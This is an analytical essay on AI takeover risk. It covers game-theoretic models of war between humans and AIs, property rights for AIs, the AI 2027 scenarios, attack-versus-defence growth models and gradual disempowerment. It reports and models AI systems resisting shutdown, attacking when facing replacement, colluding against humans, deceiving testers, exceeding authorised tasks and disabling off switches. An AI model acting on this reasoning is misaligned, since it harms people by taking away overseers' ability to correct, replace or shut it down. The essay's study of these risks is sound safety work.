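Suppose the AI and the humans each believe they have a 70% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resources. Each side then expects to get 56% of the original resources by fighting, and no deal can give both of them that much. With losses of this size, a deal is possible only if their estimated chances of winning add up to less than 125%.

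Humans have fought many wars with each other but none against AIs, and multiple-choice test scores don't show who would win such a war. Biological weapons might not affect an AI, and it might make decisions in nanoseconds. Some people might refuse to believe that an AI could be anything but a docile tool, and so see no reason to bargain with it. Both sides would also have reasons to bluff. Goldstein recommends better tests of AI abilities, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. For similar reasons, Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a broad right to privacy.

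### When one side is getting stronger

Even if both sides agree about their chances, they may fight because those chances are about to change. Suppose humans and an AI divide resources worth 1 in each of two periods. The AI's chance of winning a war is 0.2 in the first period but will rise to 0.9 in the second. Whoever wins in the first period gets the resources from both, and fighting costs each side 0.1 per period. If humans fight now, they can expect

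2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.4

If they wait, the most they can get in the first period is everything, worth 1. In the second period, the AI can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war, so it won't accept less than that in a deal. This leaves at most 0.2 for humans, and a total of

1 + 0.2 = 1.2

Humans therefore do better to attack, even though both sides could gain from avoiding war. A deal that gave humans 1.6 and the AI 0.4 over the two periods would beat the 1.4 and 0.2 they can expect from fighting. But the AI would have to accept much less than 0.8 in the second period, when nobody could hold it to its promise. If its chance of winning were going to rise only to 0.6, humans could get as much as 1.5 by waiting, and a peaceful deal would be possible.

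Historians and political scientists call such an attack a preventive war. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Powell (2006) showed that the several kinds of commitment problem Fearon described share the same basic mechanism. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the reasoning to countries, where one might attack another to stop it from developing superintelligence. That war would start before a superhuman AI existed.

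Sudden changes are especially dangerous, because gradual ones may leave time to adjust the deal. If AI abilities sometimes jump unpredictably, humans might not know when they have their last good chance to fight. Goldstein therefore suggests limiting how fast AI abilities grow, and in particular preventing AI systems from improving themselves.

But an agreement to limit the AI's growth might be hard to reach. An AI that accepts an off switch has less power to make humans keep their side of the deal. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the high ground gains a military advantage in any later dispute.

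An AI that its developer is about to replace faces the same pressure as the humans in the example, because its power is about to disappear. With the same 0.2 chance of winning and the same costs, it can expect

2 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.2

from fighting. If it waits, it gets nothing in the first period, because it can't own anything, and nothing in the second, because it no longer exists. An attack that would probably fail is still its best option.

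A relatively small payment would satisfy this AI, though. If humans paid it more than 0.2 in the first period, and it could spend the payment on its goals before they deleted it, it would do better to wait. This is a stronger argument for property rights than the hope of endless trade, because it doesn't require people to stay useful forever. But later AIs might learn to threaten a rebellion to get paid.

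If a war did start, humans and AIs might also find it hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes observe obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, because each has something to lose if the other stops. An AI might have no civilians or cities, and its data centers might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that there would be a border to respect.

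### What if the AIs side with each other?

Barnett expects rival AIs to resist a takeover, but they might join it, as most of the OpenAI agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Goldstein describes how AIs with separate goals could learn to act together. They might begin by going on strike at companies that employ them, then pool money to pay for research that benefits them all. Later they could collect taxes to fund a police force that protects them. By then they would have something like a government, which might be strong enough to resist a small country.

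Hanson's argument gives the AIs a reason not to use this power against people. Suppose ten equally strong AIs each own 9% of the world's wealth and humans own the other 10%. If the AIs rob the humans and split the proceeds equally, each gains one percentage point. But they have also shown that a large coalition may rob a weaker party, and nine of them could now do the same to the tenth. Each now has ten points to lose. Leaving aside any other losses, the robbery is a bad deal for any AI whose chance of being robbed later rises by more than 10 percentage points.

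The AIs might avoid that risk by agreeing to rob only humans. They could all easily tell humans from AIs, and human societies have drawn similar lines. Salib and Goldstein quote a passage describing how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practicing Judaism. Foreigners who had lent money to an arrested merchant couldn't get it back, so they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. The seizures therefore hurt other merchants' trade too, as Hanson's argument would suggest, but this didn't deter the Inquisition.

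Human property would be safer if AIs had so many contracts with people that robbing people would mean ruining each other. It might also help if AIs differed in design and found it hard to coordinate. Goldstein borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling: one man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if its members can't agree to rush him together. Goldstein also suggests tying AIs to particular countries by giving them some political and legal rights there. They might then be loyal to a human state rather than to other AIs, though they could also end up fighting in wars between those states.

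Rivalry alone offers less protection, because AIs can compete fiercely and still agree to take from humans. Even without an agreement, Thompson's rival AI protects people only if it would take less from them. One participant in a forum discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* finds it plausible that a powerful, unified agent with no concern for people would try to take control of humanity, but finds the outcome hard to predict if the agent is divided or cares somewhat about people.

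### Obeying the law until it no longer pays

An AI that obeys the law only because others can punish it might stop obeying when they no longer can. Giving it rights could make that happen sooner, since it could use its earnings to buy computers, weapons or political influence. For example, if AIs began with 1% of all wealth and earned 10% a year on it while people earned 3%, and both reinvested everything, the AIs would lawfully own half of all wealth after about 70 years.

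Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make things worse if they allowed a moderate-power AI to become a high-power one, because humans would have postponed a war they might have won until they were certain to lose it. But they argue that conflict with a moderate-power AI is practically certain if it has no rights, so if rights make any difference, they are more likely to help than to harm.

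This reply depends heavily on the first table. If moderately powerful AIs would usually obey their owners anyway, perhaps because training made them strongly averse to harming people, there might be no war to prevent. Rights would then give wealth to systems that weren't going to attack. Salib and Goldstein note that the relationship might not be a prisoner's dilemma. They chose that model partly because it is the hardest kind of conflict to resolve. That makes it a good test of their remedy, but it isn't a good reason to think that war is the default.

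Salib and Goldstein's main safeguard is to attach duties to the rights. An AI could keep its property and have courts enforce its contracts only if it did not buy weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight. It might also have to report how it uses its computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation had helped the AI escape control, since the violation might not have hurt anyone yet. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely, because a large number of cooperating copies could upset the balance of power.

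Fines and bans could deter an AI that had property to lose, but someone would still have to catch it breaking the law. A superhuman AI might hide its purchases behind thousands of companies. Human inspectors would probably need other AIs to trace the purchases, so enforcement would depend on how reliable those AIs were.

Even far from perfect human defenses could also make obedience worthwhile for longer. An off switch that worked 30% of the time would still give a rebellious AI a 30% chance of losing everything. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. This might harm an AI far more than it harmed people, who can do most of their computing on ordinary hardware. But the system would have to be very hard to set off by accident, and an AI planning a takeover would have a strong reason to disable it first.

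### Cleaner fish and anthills

Very unequal animals sometimes live together peacefully. Salib and Goldstein give the example of small cleaner fish, which can safely swim into a predator's mouth to eat debris from its teeth. The predator could swallow the cleaner but would then lose its cleaning services. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that a misaligned AI is quite unlikely to subjugate or eradicate humans and would more probably cooperate with or avoid them.

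These parallels show that one side can be much stronger than the other without attacking it, but the microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria once it no longer needed them. Avoidance is more promising because it doesn't depend on humans being useful, although nearly everything an AI could use at first is on Earth.

The essay's examples come from systems of mutually powerful agents, and Goldstein likewise limits his analysis to AIs whose power is roughly comparable to ours. He points out that models of strategic conflict don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the ants can't do them enough harm to matter.

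## Can a takeover scenario hold the rest of society fixed?

Many takeover scenarios put one far superior AI into a world that otherwise looks much like the present. This is odd because the research that produced such an AI would also have produced many weaker ones, and people might have spent years using those to cure diseases, repair software and watch for attacks. Similarly, a modern armored division might have conquered the world in the year 1000, but no society without engines or steelworks could have built one.

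Leaving these changes out may make a takeover look too easy. It may also give a wrong idea of what the AI would want to do, since property rights, wages and the strength of its rivals all affect whether a takeover is worth attempting. Some changes would help the AI, because a society that relied on AI for everything would be easier to take over. So a realistic scenario might still end badly, and the objection is only that nobody can predict the outcome by changing the AI and nothing else.

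### What the scenarios keep constant

How much society can change before a superhuman AI arrives depends partly on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries.

Bostrom compared takeoff speeds with the usual gap between competitors. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. If the leading AI project is a few months ahead and its takeoff lasts days, it will finish before any rival starts. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. Bostrom therefore concluded from the speed of the takeoff that there would be a single leading project, and he gave a separate chapter to worlds with many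 powerful AIs. The rest of society would stay much the same during a takeoff that lasted days.

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) is about a company that trains a single model, Alex, to do scientific research. Until the company puts Alex to work, science and the economy advance at about today's pace. Copies of Alex then fit decades of innovation into months. Cotra stated her main assumptions, which are that companies race to build the most powerful systems they can, that the training methods of the time are enough to produce a system like Alex, and that developers take only fairly basic safety measures. She was describing what would probably happen if nobody did anything more, hence the title. But because the scenario goes straight from the present to Alex, society has had no practice with slightly weaker systems.

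Much more changes in the scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tell in *AI 2027*. In their version of 2026, AI takes some jobs and creates others, the stock market rises 30%, and ten thousand people protest in Washington. China begins to merge its AI research into one state-led effort. The leading American company, which they call OpenBrain, has rivals three to nine months behind it. (They chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year for superhuman AI. Their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035.)

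Events then speed up because AI takes over AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. At a multiplier of 100, it would do five to ten years of research in 18 to 37 days. A legislature or a building site gets no such speedup unless it uses the AI too. In "Race", the darker of the scenario's two endings, an AI named Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

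The AI Futures Project later varied its scenario in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). It gave OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind, had OpenBrain's misaligned model, Agent-4, resist being shut down, and made the US government somewhat more competent. It kept the date because it thought that changing too many things at once would "muddy the analysis" and that the speed of the takeoff mattered more than the year.

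Institutions do respond in this version. After an AI's software update kills four hospital patients, Congress funds research on controlling AI. The president has rival AIs test each other for misalignment, then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. But Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and the copy is now working with China's leading AI. The outcome is invented, but it shows that a scenario can include more rivals and a better government without becoming obviously safer.

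### What if the defenders get the technology too?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in July 2025 that the leading AI in *AI 2027* gains "godlike" powers while everyone else's defenses stay about the same. Kokotajlo (2025) republished Buterin's essay with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin questioned only whether a superhuman AI could dispose of humanity so easily, not when it will arrive or whether it will be misaligned. In the scenario, people can cure cancer and aging by 2029, and he found it hard to believe that they would still have no good protection against a virus in 2030.

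In the "Race" ending, Consensus-1 infects almost everyone with a dozen engineered diseases that spread unnoticed, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin lists defenses that people are already developing. As a rough guess, better ventilation and ultraviolet lamps might cut transmission fourfold. Tests that immediately tell people they are infected might cut it threefold, and a general boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together they would reduce it by a factor of

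4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. Cutting transmission by a factor of 18 would reduce that to one or fewer, so even measles would stop spreading. Constantly testing the air for unfamiliar genetic sequences would also make it much harder for a disease to spread unnoticed.

Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and manipulation. If developers have an AI that is good enough at finding bugs, they can fix the dangerous ones before they release a program. And if everyone has a loyal AI assistant that points out manipulation, a super-persuader has to get past both the person and the assistant, which might be only slightly less intelligent than the persuader.

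He admits that a war fought with AI-designed diseases would still be extremely dangerous, and that his medical defenses wouldn't stop mosquito-sized killer drones. But the defenses don't have to be perfect, because an AI that already had a comfortable position might not risk an attack that would probably fail at least in part.

Kokotajlo replies that in his scenario, nobody is left to build these defenses by 2028. The leading companies have bought, merged with or crushed their competitors, and the remaining superintelligences are all misaligned but have won the trust of politicians. These AIs could spend heavily on defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would work. The AI researcher Abram Demski also argues in the discussion that if all the best AIs belong to one coalition, every new defense has to come from that coalition.

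Tom Davidson, another participant, suggests a way to catch the AIs doing this. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own fifty. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI missed, this would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI not to do it again. Kokotajlo doubts this would work. He says outside experts could already list things OpenAI ought to do to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and they would find that OpenAI was doing few of them. He expects that some people would conclude the company was evil and others that it had different priorities, so nothing would happen.

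Some people have recently developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots. Yudkowsky argues that if defenses naturally kept up with new dangers, someone would already have built an AI to talk these people out of their delusions.

Kokotajlo's reply works for his own scenario, but it also shows that the "Race" ending requires a misaligned superintelligence, a wave of mergers, trusting politicians and the absence of any trustworthy rival close behind. The last three are predictions about people and companies, which seem harder to get right than predictions about technology. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a forecast of the years up to 2026. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), he was "eerily accurate" about the technology, but his predictions about its social effects were mostly not even in the right direction. Kokotajlo has conceded this.

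### A race between attack and defense

A simple model shows how much difference adaptation can make. Suppose an AI's capacity to attack starts at a tenth of society's capacity to defend itself and doubles every six months. To catch up, it has to gain a factor of ten, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(10), or about 3.32, doublings. If the attack doubles every *a* months and the defense every *d* months, the attack overtakes the defense after

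*t* = 3.32 / (1/*a* − 1/*d*)

For a defense that never improves, 1/*d* is zero and *t* is 3.32 × 6, or about 20 months.

| How often the defense doubles | When the attack overtakes it |
|---|---|
| Never | After 20 months |
| Every 12 months | After 40 months |
| Every 9 months | After 60 months |
| Every 6 months | Never |

The numbers are invented, but they show how leaving out defensive progress can distort a forecast. If defenses in fact double every year, a forecaster who holds them fixed will expect the crisis in half the time it would actually take. If defenses keep pace with the attack, the forecaster will predict a crisis that doesn't happen.

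Defenders may also start late. Suppose they can use every advance the attacker makes, but only after a delay. The attacker gains on them only during the delay, and overtakes them only if it lasts longer than 3.32 doublings. If the attack doubles every six months, the defenders can be about 20 months late. If it doubles every month, they can be a little over three months late, and if it doubles every week, about three weeks.

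This helps explain a disagreement between Kokotajlo and Davidson. Kokotajlo fears that trustworthy AIs six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose to it. Davidson thinks a six-month delay would hardly matter, because building the physical infrastructure for either a defense or a takeover would take years. In the model, a six-month delay is harmless if the attack doubles every six months and disastrous if it doubles every month.

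The rate of growth could also increase. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin pointed out that if all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if they grow faster than exponentially, even a small lead gets bigger. Suppose two AIs improve along the same path, one of them six months behind. The first doubling takes six months, the next three, and the next six weeks. After ten and a half months, the leader is eight times as capable as it was at the start, and the follower has not yet doubled.

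Demski's point is harder to fit into the model because it concerns who controls the defense, not how strong it is. If nine-tenths of the defense is AI systems that would side with the attacker, the part people can rely on is no stronger than the attack on the first day. A society that improved its defenses very quickly by handing them to AIs it couldn't trust could therefore end up in more danger.

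### How slowly does power follow ability?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an AI's power, meaning its ability to change the world, would grow much more slowly than its abilities in the laboratory. After researchers invent a method, companies must turn it into products, and people and organizations must then learn to use those products.

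Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. They also compare AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess in hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without hurting anyone, whereas a car company can expand its road tests only as fast as safety allows. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

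Narayanan and Kapoor expect this gap to filter out dangerous systems. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor would also limit each AI's access to what its task requires, audit and monitor it, and strengthen the infrastructure it might attack. They accept that AI abilities may keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that AI must gain power as a result.

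Narayanan and Kapoor think most people are wrong to compare AI with a person working alone. An AI may be smarter than that person, but the people defending themselves against it would have AI as well. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

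Weapons development has physical bottlenecks too. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production. An AI could design a new weapon much faster, but it would still need materials, factories and tests, and it might have to hide all of them.

Slow diffusion doesn't clearly favor the defenders, however. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt a diagnostic tool may take just as long to install Buterin's lamps and air monitors. An attacker doesn't have to wait for its target to adopt AI, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An AI company can also use a new model for its own research the day the model finishes training. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that advanced AI would in fact spread quickly, and that controlling it without aligning it would not be enough.

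Progress since 2025 has made some of the critics' claims about what AI can't do out of date. Buterin described a common view that language models only recombine patterns they have seen, and that original thought may require techniques nobody knows how to start developing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. That problem, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s.

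Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a 2025 guide to their essay that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, but that no longer seems right. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

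Evidence from the past year also weakens the idea that reckless systems would fail early tests. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a public product, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The argument that physical bottlenecks would slow a takeover has held up better, since AI's mathematical proofs don't require factories and so don't test it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have adjusted their position. They wrote in the guide that self-improvement wouldn't remove bottlenecks outside the AI, but added in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement.

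In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) treat self-improvement as something to measure. In their first tests, AI agents did open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor et al. see a growing gap between such work and tasks with answers that are easy to check.

They also criticize two opposite simplifications of the future. Some people assume that superintelligence will sweep every institution aside, while others treat existing institutions as fixed, so that technology must fit around them. Drug trials, for instance, may slow down AI-designed medicines, but people can also redesign the trials. Defenses against a takeover can change too, so it isn't enough to know that governments and hospitals are slow today. They might become faster once they have better tools or a serious scare.

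### When is it fair to hold society fixed?

Scenario writers have a sensible reason to hold some things constant, because if everything changes at once, it is hard to tell what effect each change had. A simple scenario, like Stuart Russell's example of a robot told to fetch coffee, is enough to work out whether an AI with certain goals would have an incentive to resist shutdown. But it doesn't show that the incentive would be strong in a world with courts, competitors and markets.

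A scenario can also fairly hold society fixed if the takeoff would be over before anyone could respond. The two camps still disagree most about whether it would be. In their joint article for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the *AI 2027* group expects continuous progress that speeds up sharply once AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gradual, year-by-year growth that earlier technologies brought. A one-month takeoff would leave almost no time for new laws or new air filters, but over ten years people could replace much of the world's software, rewrite its laws and build several generations of defensive AI.

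Another defense of the simplification is that the AI would win whatever society did. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) calls the "Race" ending the only realistic path in the scenario, and finds a lot of "wildly optimistic miracles" in the happier ending. Demski argues that blocking any particular method of attack does little good, since a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better one than humans can think of.

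Holding the rest of society fixed is plausible if the AI is so far ahead that nobody else's efforts matter, but the size of its lead is in dispute. The AI has to find a method that works against defenders who have had years of help from AIs nearly as good, or must already have won those AIs over. To show that the conclusion is robust, someone has to change the social conditions and see whether the AI still wins.

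Kokotajlo invited Buterin to write a version of *AI 2027*, running to about 2035, in which people prepare defenses and the misaligned AIs fail to take over even though they have fooled the leaders of companies and governments. He predicted that Buterin would have trouble explaining who would build the defenses in time. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write scenarios of this kind because they think human choices could lead to radically different futures. That is reasonable, but it means that most of the detailed scenarios are written by people who expect a takeover.

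Assuming that the rest of society stays fixed is least reasonable in a long-range forecast. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate covered the years to 2070, and he warned that both the AIs and their opponents could change many times in that period.

### How quickly did institutions adapt in 2026?

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, predicted in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI hacking would frighten people before AI bioterrorism did. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws using OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

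News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation.

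Buterin hopes for this kind of defense, in which the defenders use AI to find the flaws first. But this was a fairly easy case, because one group of developers could write the fix for everyone, website owners had an obvious reason to install it, and no AI was trying to stop them.

OpenAI also responded quickly to a dangerous model of its own. In September, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

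LeCun and Pinker would expect competent engineers to cancel the release. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite the cancellation too, because the model failed a test before the public could use it. But canceling a release controls only what customers can use, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model. The delay was also short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026).

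Governments moved more slowly. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

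Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

The two governments also still see AI as a contest. At the United Nations in September, Trump told world leaders that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). By Sinha's count, fears about AI safety have taken over public debate about once a year since an open letter in 2023 called for a pause. Public alarm can speed up adaptation, but it may fade before officials agree on anything they can enforce.

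In 2026, programmers needed days to repair a serious flaw, a company needed weeks to replace an AI model it didn't trust, and two governments took months to agree to talk. If an AI's capacity to attack doubled every six months, as in the model, even diplomats might have time to finish negotiating. If it doubled every month, society would have to rely on programmers and companies alone.

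## Could economic and social change leave humans worse placed?

People could use the years before a superhuman AI arrives to build defenses, but they might also make themselves unnecessary in that time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through a long series of small improvements in AI, even if no AI ever attempts a takeover. Companies and governments look after people partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent, and they would need these less as AI took over the work.

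### What people's work gets them

Most people influence the economy by earning wages and spending them. A bakery has to pay its bakers, who then rent flats and buy shoes. This gives landlords and shoemakers a reason to supply what bakers want, even if no one involved cares about bakers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy's income is 100. Workers get 60 in wages and spend all of it. Business owners get 40, spend a quarter of it on themselves and reinvest the rest. Households therefore choose how to spend 70 of the 100. If AI takes over most of the work and wages fall to 5, owners get 95. If they still spend a quarter of their income on themselves, households spend only about 29. The other 71 goes into investments such as data centers and power stations, and most companies now make their money by supplying other companies.

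If the economy has also grown tenfold, households spend about 288, so people as a whole are much richer. But workers spend 50 of that, down from 60. Owners presumably reinvest because they hope to spend the money one day, so in a sense the data centers still serve people. But that depends on the owners spending it, and on the AIs that manage their investments letting them.

Culture has depended on people even more directly, because until recently only people could write songs or found religions. Movements that ruined their members' lives tended to die out. Tom Davidson, who disagrees with much of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, accepts this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive, and that constraint disappears once AI does the work. An ideology that favored giving AI more power could then spread because AI systems wrote persuasively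 for it or people had grown fond of their AI companions.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey him. The Russian tsar fell in 1917 after soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep shooting at crowds. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and staffed by AI officials and robot police would need far less from its citizens.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, compares such a government with states that depend on oil revenue. According to the paper, most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments don't depend on their labor. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for extensive public services, but citizens of both countries have very little say in government. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and remains one. The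 comparison suggests that people keep their influence more easily if they secure it before the government stops needing them.

People often use one of these systems to repair another. Voters elected politicians who regulated dangerous factories, and newspapers exposed corrupt politicians. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would weaken all three systems at once. AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying for looser rules, which would increase their profits. A government that relied on those profits for revenue would be reluctant to object, and a public that got its news and much of its companionship from AI might be reluctant too.

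### Why people would hand over control

*Takeover Not Required*, a March 2025 MIRI essay that gives its author's views and not the institute's, argues that an AI won't have to seize power grids or banks, because people will put it in charge of them. Early safety researchers assumed that nobody would be reckless enough to connect a powerful AI to the open internet. Companies now do this routinely because it makes their products more useful.

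In the essay's example, two investment firms have equally good AIs. One employs a team to work out why the AI recommends each trade before the firm acts on it, while the other just follows the recommendations. If the AI really is better than human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Suppose this lets it grow by 10% a year while the careful firm grows by 5%. If they start out the same size, the second firm will be twice as large after about 15 years.

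Carelessness can hurt a firm, though. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because of faulty software, and another company soon took it over. Skipping checks gives a firm an advantage only if its mistakes cost it less than the checks would. Regulators can make skipping checks less profitable, for example by making firms pay for the harm they cause. But a country that does this may worry about losing business to one that doesn't. Armies face a more severe version of this problem, since an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

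The pressure can begin before AI can do whole jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If teams that let their assistants make value judgments work faster than people who make their own, more and more economically important work will reflect the assistants' values, even though a person would still be nominally in charge of each team.

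Reliance on AI also gets harder to reverse. MIRI's essay gives the example of a hospital that saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it, so removing the AI would mean letting 100 more patients die each week. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights. An AI shutdown would have to last much longer and might need rival countries to agree.

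The Edison story is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody thought the country was in danger. In 2020, when people did see a danger, they made enormous sacrifices to slow the spread of Covid-19. The essay's better point is that people would first have to agree that AI was a threat, and every hospital and company that depended on it would have a reason to doubt that.

### Losing control without an enemy

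*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilization, with no realistic way to get it back. By this definition, humans could be numerous and prosperous, and hold every public office, and still be permanently disempowered.

Humans could end up worse placed even if no AI wanted that and every AI did exactly what its owner asked. A landlord's AI would find the highest rent that tenants will pay, and a political party's AI would find the slogan that wins the most votes, whether or not it is true. Landlords and parties already try to do this, but they aren't very good at it, and tenants and voters can sometimes outwit them. A superhuman AI would remove that protection even if it had no aims of its own. *Takeover Not Required*, by contrast, predicts that a superintelligence would develop goals incompatible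 with human survival. In that essay, handing infrastructure over to AI matters because a hostile AI would already be running the systems it needed.

In Carlsmith's framework, the same changes can make a takeover more attractive. Suppose an AI has no scruples, values failure at 0 and values its peaceful alternative at 0.5. While it still needs people to make chips and repair power lines, it has a 30% chance of taking over, and it values the damaged world it would win at 0.6. An attempt is worth 0.18, so the AI cooperates. Once machines do the repairs and AI systems run the police, the chance of success rises to 80% and the value of winning to 0.9. An attempt is then worth 0.72, so the AI attacks, although its goals haven't changed.

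People lose their means of deterrence too. A city whose hospitals would stop working without its AI can't credibly threaten to switch the AI off. People would also have less to offer as trading partners.

However, peace may also become more attractive to the AI. An AI that already ran most of the economy, and could mostly do as it liked, might value peace at 0.8 and see no reason to attack. People would avoid a war but would still have lost control.

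### How much work still needs people?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid work AI can do from start to finish, using 240 freelance projects that include architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each AI agent received the same brief and files as the professional, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. An agent's automation rate is the percentage of projects on which it succeeds.

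The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A client who tries the AI first still has to pay a professional whenever it fails. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *r*, trying the AI first saves money on a project with a human price *P* if

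*c* + (1 − *r*)*P* < *P*, or *P* > *c*/*r*

The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If every attempt cost that much, and clients could recognize bad work for free, the results would be:

| Date | Best automation rate | Trying AI first pays if a professional charges more than |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | $6,000 |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | $949 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | $363 |

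The average project in the index cost $633, so in a little over a year AI went from being worth trying on almost none of them to being worth trying on one of average price. It still wouldn't be worth trying on the median project, though that would quickly change if attempts became cheaper.

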